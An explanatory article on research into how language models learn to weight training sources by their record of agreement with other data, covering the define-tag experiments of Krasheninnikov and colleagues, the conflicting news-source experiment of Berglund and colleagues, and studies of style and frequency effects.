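# How Language Models Learn Which Sources to Trust in Their Training Data

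## What does it mean for a language model to trust a source?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to produce text by predicting the next word in a very large body of writing. That writing comes from sources of unequal accuracy, such as encyclopedias, scientific papers, books, news sites, forums and chat logs. Source trust is a model's tendency to learn more from some of these sources than from others, and to rely on what it learned from them when it later answers questions. "Trust" here describes a measurable pattern in what a model learns and doesn't imply that the model has an attitude. A few experiments since 2023 suggest that ordinary training can produce this tendency, even when nobody tells the model which sources are accurate. Most of these experiments used small artificial datasets, so it is still unclear how much the tendency matters in the models people use every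 day.

### Training, parameters and prompts

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) at every position in the training text. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for". A model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 of coming next, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Training works to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. If the text continues with "all", the loss is −log 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53.

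The forecasts depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the network turns input into output. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. Gradient descent then shifts every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The update replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the loss on a batch of text and η sets the step size. Facts enter the parameters as a by-product of this process. To predict the end of the sentence "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is Virginia Woolf", a model needs parameters that somehow encode who wrote the book.

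Fine-tuning continues the same process on new text after pretraining. It is convenient because it lets researchers take a model that can already use language and train it on a few thousand texts whose content they fully control.

Neither stage includes a check on facts. The loss measures how well the prediction matches the text, whether the text is true or false. Jurafsky and Martin write that the training algorithms they describe have no way to enforce that a model's output is correct.

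Text can also reach a model through the prompt, the passage that a user supplies when asking for a response. A prompt changes the network's activations, the temporary values it computes while processing the passage, but not its parameters. Researchers call learning from the prompt in-context learning. If a user pastes in a document that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model may answer accordingly for the rest of the conversation, but the next user starts with the same parameters and without the document. A sentence in the training data can influence an answer only through the parameters, because the text itself is no longer present when a user asks a question. Researchers call the use of information from training documents that are absent from the current prompt out-of-context learning.

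Out-of-context learning is easy to confuse with out-of-context reasoning, which is narrower. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, uses "out-of-context reasoning" for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that requires real inference and none of the steps appear in the prompt. One of his examples asks who won the Nobel Prize in literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and requires an immediate answer. A model that answers "Camilo José Cela" has presumably combined two facts inside the network, that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won that year. Out-of-context learning also includes recalling a single fact.

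### Internalization

A language model can store a sentence without relying on it. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) say that a model "internalizes" a text if it treats the content as true when it answers related questions. Their example is the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". Suppose a model has trained on this sentence, and a user who does not mention it asks how to get to the tower. Directions to Rome would show that the model had internalized the claim. Reciting the sentence would be much weaker evidence, because a model can memorize the words without using them to answer other questions.

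Internalization comes in degrees. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured it as the fraction of new questions that a model answered exactly as the training statements implied, so a model could internalize one group of statements more than another. They acknowledge that they offer no formal definition beyond such tests, so two teams that asked the same model different questions could disagree about whether it had internalized a claim.

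### Why the loss does not settle the matter

The same research group illustrates its main question with Wikipedia and 4chan, an anonymous message board. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, a July 2024 post that shares the paper's title, Krasheninnikov supposes that a model's training data include a Wikipedia page stating that "bgn" means Charles Darwin and a 4chan page stating that "qwe" means Marie Curie. Both strings are nonsense, so the model has no earlier information about either. A human reader who knew the two sites would probably believe the Wikipedia page more readily, and the group asks whether a model would too.

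The training objective seems to give a language model no reason to trust one source more than another. Suppose a Wikipedia page says "bgn means Charles Darwin" and a 4chan page says "qwe means Marie Curie". To predict both pages well, the model must assign a high probability to each name in its context, and gradient descent can push the loss on both sentences close to zero. If the model gave the 4chan statement a low probability because the site is often wrong, its loss would be higher, since the task is to predict what the page contains, whether or not it is true.

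A low loss on a sentence doesn't fully determine what a model has learned from it. Many parameter settings predict "qwe means Marie Curie" equally well on a 4chan page but can give different answers when someone asks in which century qwe was born. The network may have encoded something like "4chan pages contain this sentence", or it may apply everything it has encoded about Curie to qwe. In experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, training losses on statements from reliable and unreliable sources were practically identical, yet the models' later answers followed the reliable source's statements more often.

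Other documents can create a preference. If more pages in the corpus describe qwe as a physicist who worked in Paris, then linking qwe to Curie helps predict those pages, and gradient descent will favour parameters that make the link. The content of a Wikipedia article is, according to the paper, likely to help predict a wide variety of other text, and a 4chan post is likely to help less. Training is therefore likely to favour parameters that connect old Wikipedia statements with the rest of the data.

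If a new Wikipedia page defines a string found nowhere else in the corpus, treating the definition as true does not lower the loss on any text, because no other page depends on it. The surprising claim in this research is that a model may still internalize the definition more because the page resembles pages that were useful before. Past experience with a source would then affect how much the model learns from later text, even when learning it does not immediately improve prediction.

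Krasheninnikov finds it incomplete to say that the model has simply learned what a source's mark means, much as a reader learns that "allegedly" weakens the claim that follows. A learned meaning would explain how a model handles a marked statement in its prompt, but not why the mark should affect how training on the statement changes the parameters.

He answers yes to the Wikipedia question, but the experiments behind that answer used no pages from Wikipedia or 4chan. Random strings stood in for the two sites, and the main tests used a 2.8-billion-parameter model and a dataset covering 4,000 famous people. The 2024 paper lists its reliance on toy datasets as a limitation and leaves reproducing the effect on realistic training data to future work.

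### Three behaviours that pass for trust

A language model's trust in a source can mean any of three behaviours, and researchers test for each differently.

A model may trust one source more than another in the sense that it internalizes more of the first source's statements during training. To test for this, researchers train a model on statements from two sources, then ask it questions that depend on those statements without showing them again. The title of the 2024 paper uses "trust" in this sense, and the puzzle about Wikipedia and 4chan is only about this kind of trust.

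A model may also defer to a source named in the prompt. To test this, researchers give the model two conflicting passages, one attributed to, say, a government agency and the other to a blog, and record which one its answer follows. The model's parameters stay fixed during the test, so any preference must come from earlier training. The preference affects how the model uses a text in the prompt and does not change what the model has stored.

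Finally, a model may state that a source is reliable, for example by answering that Wikipedia is more accurate than 4chan. This behaviour is the easiest to test, but it is the weakest evidence about the other two. The model is predicting likely text, so what people have written about the two sites' reputations can shape its answer. It could repeat the common opinion and still internalize a false claim as fully from a 4chan thread as from an encyclopedia.

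Krasheninnikov and colleagues designed their experiment so that a source's existing reputation could not affect the results. Each source is a random string of six characters, called a "define tag", placed in front of the statements that belong to it. Pretraining gives the models no information about the accuracy of these strings, so any systematic difference between the tags has to come from the fine-tuning. The researchers also ran a version in which the statements appeared in the prompt, directly before the questions. The models used the statements, as in any case of in-context learning, but the effect on later learning did not appear. The researchers had expected this, because statements in a prompt do not change a model's parameters.

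People worried that falsehoods in a training corpus will turn up as facts in a model's answers need to know how much the model internalizes from each source, while people who ask a chatbot to summarize web pages need to know how much it defers to sources in the prompt. Findings about one don't automatically apply to the other.

### Reliable means in agreement with other text

A model in training receives only tokens, with no access to the person or institution behind them. A "source" can therefore only be a recurring feature of those tokens, such as a web address, a house style or a stock phrase. Any signal of reliability must also be in the tokens.

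In the experiments, trust has a narrow meaning, based on whether statements with a given tag fit the question-and-answer pairs in the rest of the data. Statements with one tag link an invented name to a famous person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra, and the answers about xyz fit Cleopatra. For example, the answer to a question about what xyz did is "Queen". Statements with the other tag link "abc" to Socrates, but the answers about abc never fit Socrates; they might place abc in the United Kingdom. The first tag counts as reliable and the second as unreliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the first kind of statement true, but they define true as consistent with the question-and-answer pairs.

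The researchers made up the name xyz, so within the experiment the claim that xyz is Cleopatra can only be judged by whether it agrees with the rest of the training data. This is a sensible standard, since a model learning from text alone has nothing else to compare a statement with. Outside the experiment, however, an accurate source can disagree with most of the others. If a hundred pages in a corpus repeat a popular myth about a battle and one page by a historian corrects it, the historian is accurate but, by this measure, the least reliable source on the subject.

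Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise the same problem as a risk of the effect. They suggest that conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings, if prevalent enough, could seem to support each other consistently and so mislead a model, whether or not anyone intended it. They expect widespread or even dominant social biases to cause similar problems.

The make-up of the corpus therefore matters. Jurafsky and Martin describe how developers filter web text with classifiers, often built to favour material that resembles Wikipedia, books and certain chosen websites, and note that authors from the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of the training data. A source that shares those authors' assumptions will probably agree with more of the corpus, for reasons that may have little to do with accuracy. The synthetic experiments cannot show whether this agreement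 raises the source's standing in a large commercial model.

### The names of the effect

The literature uses several names for one phenomenon. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2023) introduced it as out-of-context meta-learning in *Out-of-Context Meta-Learning in Large Language Models*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) then called it meta-out-of-context learning, or meta-OCL, in *Meta- (out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks*, a workshop paper at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference. This second paper added an experiment on images. Both names contrast the effect with in-context learning, which Brown and colleagues popularized in 2020.

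The full 2024 paper settled on the term "implicit meta-learning". Meta-learning means learning how to learn. The best-known method, MAML, deliberately searches for starting parameters from which later training will generalize well. "Implicit" means that ordinary training arrived at such parameters without anyone designing it to. Krasheninnikov recalls that the older wording confused many people. As an example, he says that NeurIPS rejected the paper although every reviewer had voted to accept it.

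The new name is somewhat ambiguous, because Genewein and colleagues (2023) had also described a form of implicit meta-learning. Theirs occurs over the successive steps of a single sequence, while the effect discussed here builds up over many separate parameter updates. Some later work still uses the name in the newer sense. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), for example, lists the greater internalization of reliable sources under implicit meta-learning. Researchers now use the phrase "out-of-context" mainly in the study of out-of-context reasoning.

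## Do models learn more from a source that has been right before?

The main direct evidence that models learn more from a source that has been right before comes from an experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, presented at ICML 2024. They fine-tuned a language model in two stages. In the first, statements that began with one random string agreed with the rest of the training data, and statements that began with another contradicted it. In the second, the model trained on new statements, each beginning with one of the same two strings. When it then answered questions about the new statements, it relied more on those that began with the reliable string. The difference was small but too consistent to be due to chance.

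### The training data

The researchers started from a database of about 2.23 million notable people and kept the 4,000 with the most Wikipedia readers, 2,000 men and 2,000 women. They generated six questions about each person, on gender, date of birth, date of death, region, occupation and nationality. The people had to be famous because the model can only detect whether a definition fits the answers if it has learned facts about them in pretraining, such as that Cleopatra was a queen and that Socrates did not live in the United Kingdom.

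They then replaced each name with an alias, a random string of five characters, which their examples shorten to three. "What did Cleopatra do?" became "What did xyz do?", and the answer remained "Queen". They also replaced years before 1900 with centuries, and years from 1900 to 1999 with decades, because an exact date can identify a person without any definition. A model that learns that the person behind an alias was born on 20 July 356 BC hardly needs to read that the alias means Alexander the Great. The researchers suspect that changing the dates may have been unnecessary.

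A definition consists of a define tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". A longer format also worked, with the tag followed by "According to many texts, xyz refers to Cleopatra".

With the unreliable tag, only the definition doesn't match the answers. The answers about each alias always agree with each other and describe a real person in the database. For example, the answers about abc never fit Socrates but fit a nineteenth-century king who lived in the UK.

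Krasheninnikov and colleagues randomly divided the 4,000 people into eight groups. They report each group's size as a share of the total, and the counts below are calculated from those shares.

| Stage | People | Definitions in training | Questions in training | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | Reliable tag, name fits the answers | Yes, with aliases | Establishes a good record |
| One | 1,000 | Unreliable tag, name contradicts the answers | Yes, with aliases | Establishes a bad record |
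| One | 400 | None | Yes, with aliases | Shows what definitions add |
| One | 400 | None | Yes, with real names | Shows what aliases cost |
| Two | 320 | Reliable tag | None | Main comparison |
| Two | 320 | Unreliable tag | None | Main comparison |
| Two | 320 | A tag absent from stage one | None | Comparison with an unknown source |
| Two | 240 | None | None | Shows the score from guessing |

Every definition and every question-and-answer pair was a separate training example. Developers often pack several short texts into one sequence to save computing time, but the researchers avoided this because a definition and a question could have ended up side by side, and the model could have learned to read the answer from the definition.

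### One alias in each stage

The two stages use different aliases and share only the tags, so following the experiment means tracking a tag from an alias in one stage to an alias in the other.

Suppose "qwerty" is the reliable tag. In stage one, the model trains on "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" and, separately, on five of the six questions about xyz. The researchers pick one question at random for each person and hold it back as a test. If the test question is "What did xyz do?", a model that has not linked xyz to Cleopatra can still make an informed guess based on the other answers, which show that xyz was a woman born in the first century BC. A model that has made the link can use everything it learned about Cleopatra in pretraining, and will probably answer "Queen".

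The link also makes the five training answers easier to predict, so training favours it. Training discourages linking abc to Socrates, because a model that did so would predict ancient Greece when the answer is the UK.

In stage two, the model trains on "qwerty bgn Darwin" but on no questions about bgn. In the researchers' illustration, the model answers "King" when asked before this training what bgn did, which is a good guess for an unknown alias because the data contain many royals. After the training, it answers "Scientist". The model also trains on the alias qwe with the unreliable tag and the name Curie, but it still answers "King" when asked what qwe did.

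The illustration simplifies the result. The researchers measured a difference between two averages over hundreds of aliases, which does not guarantee the outcome for any particular alias.

### Why stage two isolates a change in learning

In stage one, the training objective is enough to explain a difference between the tags, because using definitions with the reliable tag helped the model predict the training answers and so lowered its loss. Stage two removes that incentive because it contains no questions and shares no people or aliases with stage one.

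The scoring is the same for both tags. An answer about bgn counts as correct if it is true of Darwin, and an answer about qwe counts as correct if it is true of Curie, even though qwe's definition carried the unreliable tag. Nothing in the stage-two data shows that qwe's definition is worse than bgn's. A model that ignored the tags would score about the same on both groups.

The test questions also contain no tags. "What did bgn do?" is worded the same whichever tag introduced bgn, so the model cannot use the tag to decide how far to believe the definition when it answers. The tag was present only while the model trained on the definition, so any effect on the answer must come from how the tag changed that training's effect on the parameters. The model could have acquired this sensitivity only in stage one, which is why Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this meta-learning.

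They point out that the habit would have been useful if stage two had included questions like those in stage one, because a model that internalized the reliable tag's definitions more would have predicted the answers better.

The researchers also trained on both stages' data at once and found the effect just as strong. They consider this version less clean because what the model learns about the old aliases can interact with what it learns about the new ones.

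### How large the effect is

The main experiment used the openly available model Pythia-2.8B. Stage one ran for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, and stage two for 10, with 256 examples in each batch. Stage two had 960 definitions, so its ten epochs came to only about 40 parameter updates. The difference between the tags arose during those updates.

The researchers repeated the procedure 20 times with different random seeds. Each seed produced new aliases, new tags and a new division of the people into groups, so an accidental property of one string, such as a resemblance to a real word, can't account for the average. The score was exact match, the share of answers that were exactly right.

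In stage one, compared with aliases that had no definitions, models did better on aliases with reliable definitions and slightly worse on aliases with unreliable definitions. In stage two, they did better on new aliases with the reliable tag than on new aliases with the unreliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences "small but significant", but they plot the scores as curves and don't give a number for the gap in their text. "Significant" here means that the average gap would probably reappear in another 20 runs, not that it is large. The 95% confidence intervals over the 20 repetitions were so narrow that many are invisible in the plots.

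The six questions measure it only roughly. Some are close to multiple choice, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues noted in the 2023 version, and models scored well above zero even on people whom the fine-tuning data never mentioned. Half of the 4,000 people are men, so a model that always answers "male" would get about half of the gender questions right, which would add roughly eight percentage points to its average score over all six questions. Correct guesses raise the scores of both groups and leave less room for a difference between them.

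The researchers therefore also asked directly who an alias was, with questions such as "What is the name of xyz?". No such question appeared in training, and a model is unlikely to guess the right name out of thousands. Scores were lower overall, but the gap between the tags grew substantially. The same ordering appeared with all four wordings, which asked for the alias's name, what it meant, what it stood for and who it was. This is stronger evidence than the attribute questions provide, because the model had to apply what it had internalized to a new kind of question.

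### When a tag is right only most of the time

No real source is always right or always wrong. To approximate this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues made some of the definitions with the reliable tag in stage one contradict the answers, and made an equal share of those with the unreliable tag agree with them. They varied α, the fraction of definitions with the reliable tag that were correct, so the fraction for the unreliable tag was 1 − α.

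At α = 0.5, both tags were right half the time, so a tag carried no information. The models treated the tags alike, and whether they internalized a definition depended only on whether it agreed with the answers. This control shows that two random strings do not produce the effect unless one has been right more often than the other. The gap between the tags grew as α rose.

At α = 0.95, one in 20 definitions with the mostly reliable tag was wrong, and one in 20 with the mostly unreliable tag was right. The models internalized the wrong definitions from the better source more than the right definitions from the worse source, so a source's record had more influence than whether the individual definition was correct. For example, suppose "qwerty" has been right 19 times and now links an alias to Socrates, while five training answers describe a British king. The models would tend to internalize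 that definition more than a correct one from the worse source, despite the contradiction.

The ranking might have been different on a test where direct evidence could determine the answer. The researchers asked for the alias's name, and in the main experiment, when the definition named one person and the answers described another, the models never gave the second person's name. In practice, the models could get a name only from a definition, so the five answers could at most weaken a link to the wrong person.

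The mirrored design also limits what the result implies for ordinary text. When the better source was right 95% of the time, the worse one was right only 5%. Most websites, including careless ones, are right about most things they mention. The experiment did not include two mostly accurate sources with one somewhat better than the other, which is probably the usual situation in a training corpus.

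### The order of the words

The standard definition gives the tag, then the alias, then the person. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried all six orders and found that the order mattered a great deal.

When the alias came after the person, as in "Cleopatra xyz", models did very badly at identifying who the alias was, and the effect disappeared. The likely cause is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". Training on "Cleopatra xyz" teaches a model to produce xyz after Cleopatra, but the test starts from xyz and requires Cleopatra. If the model has not learned the connection in that direction, the tag cannot strengthen or weaken it.

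The effect on this question appeared only when the person came last, in the order tag, alias, person or alias, tag, person. It was absent when the tag came last, as in "xyz Cleopatra qwerty", although a weaker effect appeared on the questions about attributes such as occupation (p = 4.8 × 10⁻⁸).

A possible reason for this, which the researchers do not offer, is that a language model predicts each token from the tokens before it. When the tag comes last, the model predicts "Cleopatra" without having seen the tag, so only the part of the update that comes from predicting the tag can depend on the source. If the same holds in real corpora, a web address at the top of a page could affect how much a model learns from the text below it, while a signature at the bottom would have much less effect.

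The order person, alias, tag gave an unusual result. The two tags did not differ significantly in stage one (p = 0.14), but a gap appeared on the attribute questions in stage two. This happened because scores for the unreliable tag fell, and scores for people the model had never trained on fell too. The researchers suspect a different mechanism, so this gap shouldn't count as further support for the main finding.

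### Other models and other data

Within the Pythia family, the effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with model size. The researchers expected this, since the test depends on facts that small models may not have learned. A model that hasn't learned where Socrates lived cannot detect that a definition is wrong. The trend therefore does not show that larger models are better at judging sources, since they may only have learned more about the 4,000 people.

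The larger GPT-Neo models and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 also showed the effect. Smaller batches of training examples strengthened it in Pythia, which is relevant to the explanation based on gradient descent.

The researchers also built a dataset of about 6,900 books, films and other creative works, with four questions on each, such as where the story is set or the author's first name. Pythia-2.8B showed the effect on every type of question over 30 seeds, although the gap on attribute questions looked smaller than with famous people. Only the largest GPT-Neo model showed the effect on this dataset. The researchers attribute the smaller gap to harder questions, which fits the idea that the effect depends on the model's knowledge.

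The evidence from T5-3B is much weaker than the main text suggests. T5 has an encoder that reads the input and a separate decoder that writes the output, whereas the other language models consist of a single network that continues a text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues list T5 among the models in which they replicated their results and conclude that the effect is not specific to one architecture. Their appendix is more doubtful:

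- With all the data in a single stage, something like the effect was "seemingly present", but accuracy fell during training and the researchers say that it is not clear what was going on.
- With two stages and the famous people, the stage-one difference was barely visible. The caption reports that "ICL", the abbreviation for in-context learning, is clearly present, which is probably a slip for implicit meta-learning, since the prompts contained no definitions.
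- With two stages and the creative works, neither the stage-one difference nor the effect in stage two seemed to be there.

Two experiments did not use pretrained language models. In the simpler one, aliases stood for whole numbers from 0 to 99, and each question asked whether an alias's number appeared in a list of eight. For example, if a definition linked xyz to 42, the correct answer for a list that included 42 was "Yes". The researchers trained a small Pythia network from scratch on 8,000 aliases. Across 50 seeds the effect was weak but statistically very clear, so it does not require pretraining on a large body of text.

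In this toy version, each alias in stage one came with 12 training questions. When the researchers increased that number, the network could easily reach 99% on held-out questions, and the definitions stopped making a difference in both stages. The network apparently learned enough about each alias from the questions alone that it didn't need the definitions, so it had no reason to learn which tag to rely on. Models may therefore develop preferences between sources mainly when those sources supply something that the rest of the data does not make obvious, though a single toy task is weak evidence for a general rule.

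The other experiment used images. An alias was a three-by-three grid of handwritten digits, and its meaning was a matching grid of letters. In a definition, a row of black and white squares above the digits served as the tag, and the network had to output all nine letters. In a question, one digit had a border around it, and the network had to output only the letter for that cell. The researchers trained a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, with 28.6 million parameters. With about 50 or more aliases in the data, it performed much better on new aliases with the reliable pattern than on those with the unreliable one, and the advantage grew with the number of aliases. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fairly call this setting "somewhat contrived", but it still shows that the effect is not limited to language or to the transformer, the network design behind today's language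 models.

### Results that fit the account badly

The models must have absorbed some of the unreliable source's false links, because in stage one they scored slightly lower on aliases defined with the unreliable tag than on aliases with no definition. In 2023 Krasheninnikov and colleagues called this "a bit surprising", because absorbing the links could make the training answers harder to predict, and concluded that usefulness cannot be the only reason a model internalizes a statement. The 2024 paper suggests a simpler cause, that the model associates the alias with the name because they appear next to each other in the text.

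In the version of the experiment that put definitions in the prompt, models learned to ignore definitions with the unreliable tag, including new ones. A model can evidently disregard a source when the source's tag is in the prompt. But when the model has already stored a statement in its parameters, the source's bad record only reduces the statement's influence, which is less encouraging for anyone hoping that models will filter out falsehoods during training.

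On the question about an alias's name, models seem to have done better with a tag that was absent from stage one than with the reliable tag, although a source with no record might be expected to rank between a good one and a bad one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues present this as a sign that the preference for the reliable tag does not fully carry over to unfamiliar types of question, and say that they are "unsure how to explain this result". Both remarks make sense only if the new tag beat the reliable one, because beating only the unreliable tag would not have been puzzling. The control with the new tag was added in 2024 and is not among the groups that Krasheninnikov and colleagues list for the 2023 experiment.

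If the ranking is right, stage one may have taught the models to discount the unreliable tag rather than to favour the reliable one. A model that only discounts bad sources would give a new website as much influence as an encyclopedia with a long record of accuracy, until it had seen enough text contradicting the website. If it instead favoured good sources, the new site would have less influence until it had built up its own record of accuracy.

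The other results do not settle which of these happened. When the researchers trained on the data from both stages at once, models learned more from text with the reliable tag than from text with the new one, as the account predicts, so the order of training may matter. The experiment supports the claim that models learn more from a reliable source than from an unreliable one. Its evidence that they learn more from a reliable source than from an unknown one is much weaker.

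### Limits and replication

The researchers' main reservation is that they cannot conclusively explain the effect. They write that ordinary training produces it "given certain data properties", which they do not yet fully understand. They measured gradients, probed the network's activations and tried "is" and "is not" as tags. The results provide some evidence about the competing explanations but do not settle which is right.

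Krasheninnikov and colleagues also leave open whether the effect is distinct from more "mundane" forms of generalization. A sceptic could say that any learning system treats new examples like the old ones they resemble, and that definitions beginning with "qwerty" resemble one another, so the word "trust" adds little. The reply, which Krasheninnikov also gives when discussing learned meanings, is that the tag changed what training did to the parameters. Nobody has yet supplied the formal definition needed to tell whether that is a real distinction or a matter of description. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ask whether random forests, a much older method that combines many decision trees, would show the same effect. If so, it would look less like a special capacity of neural networks.

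Repeating the main experiment would take only about 120 hours on a single graphics processor, at about six hours for each of the 20 seeds. The code and data are public, but there appears to be no independent replication from 2025 or 2026, successful or failed.

A later paper, *Out-of-Context Abduction*, reinterprets the result as abduction, which means inferring the hypothesis that best explains a set of observations. Here the hypotheses are that a given source is or is not reliable, the relevant facts are the source's statements, and the observations are the answers that those statements imply or contradict. This describes stage one well, because the model sees both the statements and the answers. Stage two has no answers to explain, so the account needs a further step, in which the model applies its earlier conclusion about a tag to statements that nothing in the data confirms. The reinterpretation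 adds no new test of that step, and the evidence for it still comes from the one research group.

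## What does a model learn when two sources contradict each other?

Sources in ordinary text often contradict each other, but in the tag experiment they never disagreed about the same person because each alias had only one definition. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained a model on two sources that contradicted each other on every point, and the model mostly repeated the source that the rest of the data supported. When the data contains no evidence of either source's reliability, the model usually favors the claim that appears more often. Few experiments vary both reliability and frequency, so it is harder to predict what a model learns when the less reliable source's claim appears more often.

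### Two news sources and sixty chatbots

Berglund and colleagues were studying situational awareness, which they define roughly as a model knowing that it is a model and whether someone is testing it. A model could learn such things from papers and web pages about AI systems, but some of these are out of date, mistaken or dishonest. To learn accurate information about itself, it would need to rely more on some sources than on others.

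The researchers invented 60 chatbots and two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, that always disagreed about which task each chatbot performs. For example, TechNews might report that a chatbot replies in German, while BusinessNews reports that it replies with the antonym of an adjective. They used OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 in its base version, which has not been trained to follow instructions.

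For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained what the paper calls demonstrations. Each was another description of the chatbot, not an example of it at work, and it matched either the TechNews or the BusinessNews version without naming a source. A source's reliability was the share of demonstrations that matched it. At 75% reliability for TechNews, about 30 of the 40 demonstrations matched TechNews and about 10 matched BusinessNews. The researchers randomly chose which source was right about each chatbot.

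The other 20 chatbots each had two conflicting descriptions and no demonstration. After fine-tuning, the model predicted a task for each chatbot, and the researchers recorded how often it gave the TechNews version. They repeated the fine-tuning five times at each level of reliability.

| Reliability of TechNews | Reliability of BusinessNews | Share of answers matching TechNews (standard deviation) |
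|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.98 (0.02) |
| 90% | 10% | 1.00 (0.00) |
| 75% | 25% | 0.92 (0.06) |
| 50% | 50% | 0.60 (0.07) |

The model followed the better source almost every time, even when that source had been wrong about a quarter of the chatbots. The scores count only which task the model named, so they do not measure how strong the preference was. A model could name the TechNews task nearly every time while giving it only slightly more probability than the competing one.

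The paper reports no separate baseline, such as the score of a model trained without demonstrations. Its only control is the condition in which both sources were right half the time. A model with no preference between the sources would match TechNews in about half its answers there, and GPT-3 matched it in 60%. With only 20 test chatbots, chance could explain much of the excess. The name may also have contributed, since GPT-3 could have learned in pretraining to associate a name like TechNews with better reporting on chatbots. The design cannot rule this out because BusinessNews was never the more reliable source. The name alone cannot explain the rise from 60% to 92%, though, because it was the same in both conditions.

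### Recalling a claim and acting on it

Both this experiment and the tag experiment varied reliability by degrees, and in both the worse source was wrong as often as the better one was right. But Berglund and colleagues gave their sources names made of ordinary words instead of random strings, and their sources made incompatible claims about the same chatbot. They also trained the model on all the data at once, so the demonstrations that rewarded agreement with TechNews were still in the data while the model learned the disputed descriptions. The tag experiment removed that incentive in its second stage.

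Their test was also easier in that the model only had to state the chatbot's task, not perform it. In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven chatbots and then prompted it to respond as each one, without repeating the description. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, it performed the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. With 300 paraphrases of each description instead, the figure rose to 17%. Recalling the descriptions was much easier, and even the smallest models could do it with enough data.

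Berglund and colleagues tried to combine the two designs, so that a model would have to behave the way the more reliable source described, but they call the early results inconclusive. The source experiment therefore shows only which of two claims a model repeats, not how far it internalized either.

### Agreement with the majority

A similar experiment on a smaller model gave the same kind of result. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people with five details each: birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. They wrote conflicting biographies that began with phrases such as "According to", followed by the name of an invented newspaper. The newspapers fell into two groups, A and B.

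For some of the people, the training data also included biographies with no source, and the researchers varied the ratio of those agreeing with group A to those agreeing with group B. For the rest, the data contained only one biography from each group. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-2-7B and measured how often it gave a higher probability to group A's version of a detail than to group B's.

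When the supporting biographies were evenly split, the score was close to 0.5. As group A's share of them grew, the score rose for all five details, even though each disputed person had one biography from each side. At a ratio of nine to one, the preference grew during training and levelled off at about the tenth pass through the data.

In another version, every biography cited "Global News" with a volume number, and the two groups differed only in whether that number was below or above 1,000. The model still developed a preference, so the preference did not depend on learning a list of newspaper names. Li and colleagues propose that models detect features that indicate agreement with other data and use them to select what to learn. As in the tag experiment, the selection is based on agreement with other text rather than on truth.

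The source's position in the text also mattered. The model's internal representations of newspapers from the same group became similar when the newspaper's name came at the start of a biography, but the two groups were not distinguishable when it came at the end. This fits the tag experiment, where the effect was weaker when the tag came last.

### Contradictions with no record to go by

Li and colleagues also tested conflicting biographies without any supporting evidence, so that only the style of writing could favor one version over the other. LLaMA-2-7B preferred details from newspaper-style text to those from novel-style text in 63.9% of comparisons, and correctly spelled text to badly spelled text in 59.5%. Newspapers and scientific reports were about even, at 50.3%. These preferences must come from pretraining, but further training could change them. The preference for newspapers over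 novels disappeared when the researchers added biographies that supported the two versions equally. It reversed when the added biographies supported the novels' version nine to one.

When style and source don't help a model choose between contradictory claims, how often each claim appears matters a great deal. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions and no named sources. When the incorrect solutions all followed one false rule and were as common as the correct ones, the models preferred neither. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons. When 80% did, they preferred it in 90%.

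The result was different when the errors did not follow a rule. Krestnikov measured the correct answer's share of the probability the model gave to all the answers his error generator could produce. When each problem had one correct and one random wrong solution, a model that copied the frequencies in its training data would give the correct answer 50%. The largest of his main models, with 86 million parameters, gave it 59%. With four random errors for each correct solution, copying would give 20%, and a model of the same size gave 36% in a similar test. Smaller models showed no such advantage on the main dataset. Consistent errors were therefore much harder to filter out than random ones, although models did somewhat favor the truth over one false rule of a different design, for reasons Krestnikov leaves open.

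He found similar results with text from Wikipedia. In half of the training paragraphs he replaced names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models preferred the original paragraph in only 46 to 49% of comparisons.

An earlier paper, *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023), studied how often words appear near the subject of a question, which is a looser measure than how often a claim appears. Its project page gives a hypothetical example in which a model answers that the capital of Canada is Toronto, because "Toronto" appears with "Canada" more often than "Ottawa" does. A model can make this kind of mistake even if no source claims that Toronto is the capital.

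*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) provides evidence that frequency affects a model's later answers. Its experiment used 50 pairs of fictional people and varied only how often each person appeared with certain keywords. Greater exposure shifted the model's later choice between the two people in the expected direction in all nine combinations of model and random seed. But the size of the shift varied widely, with an average slope about ten times steeper for a Ministral model than for a Llama model.

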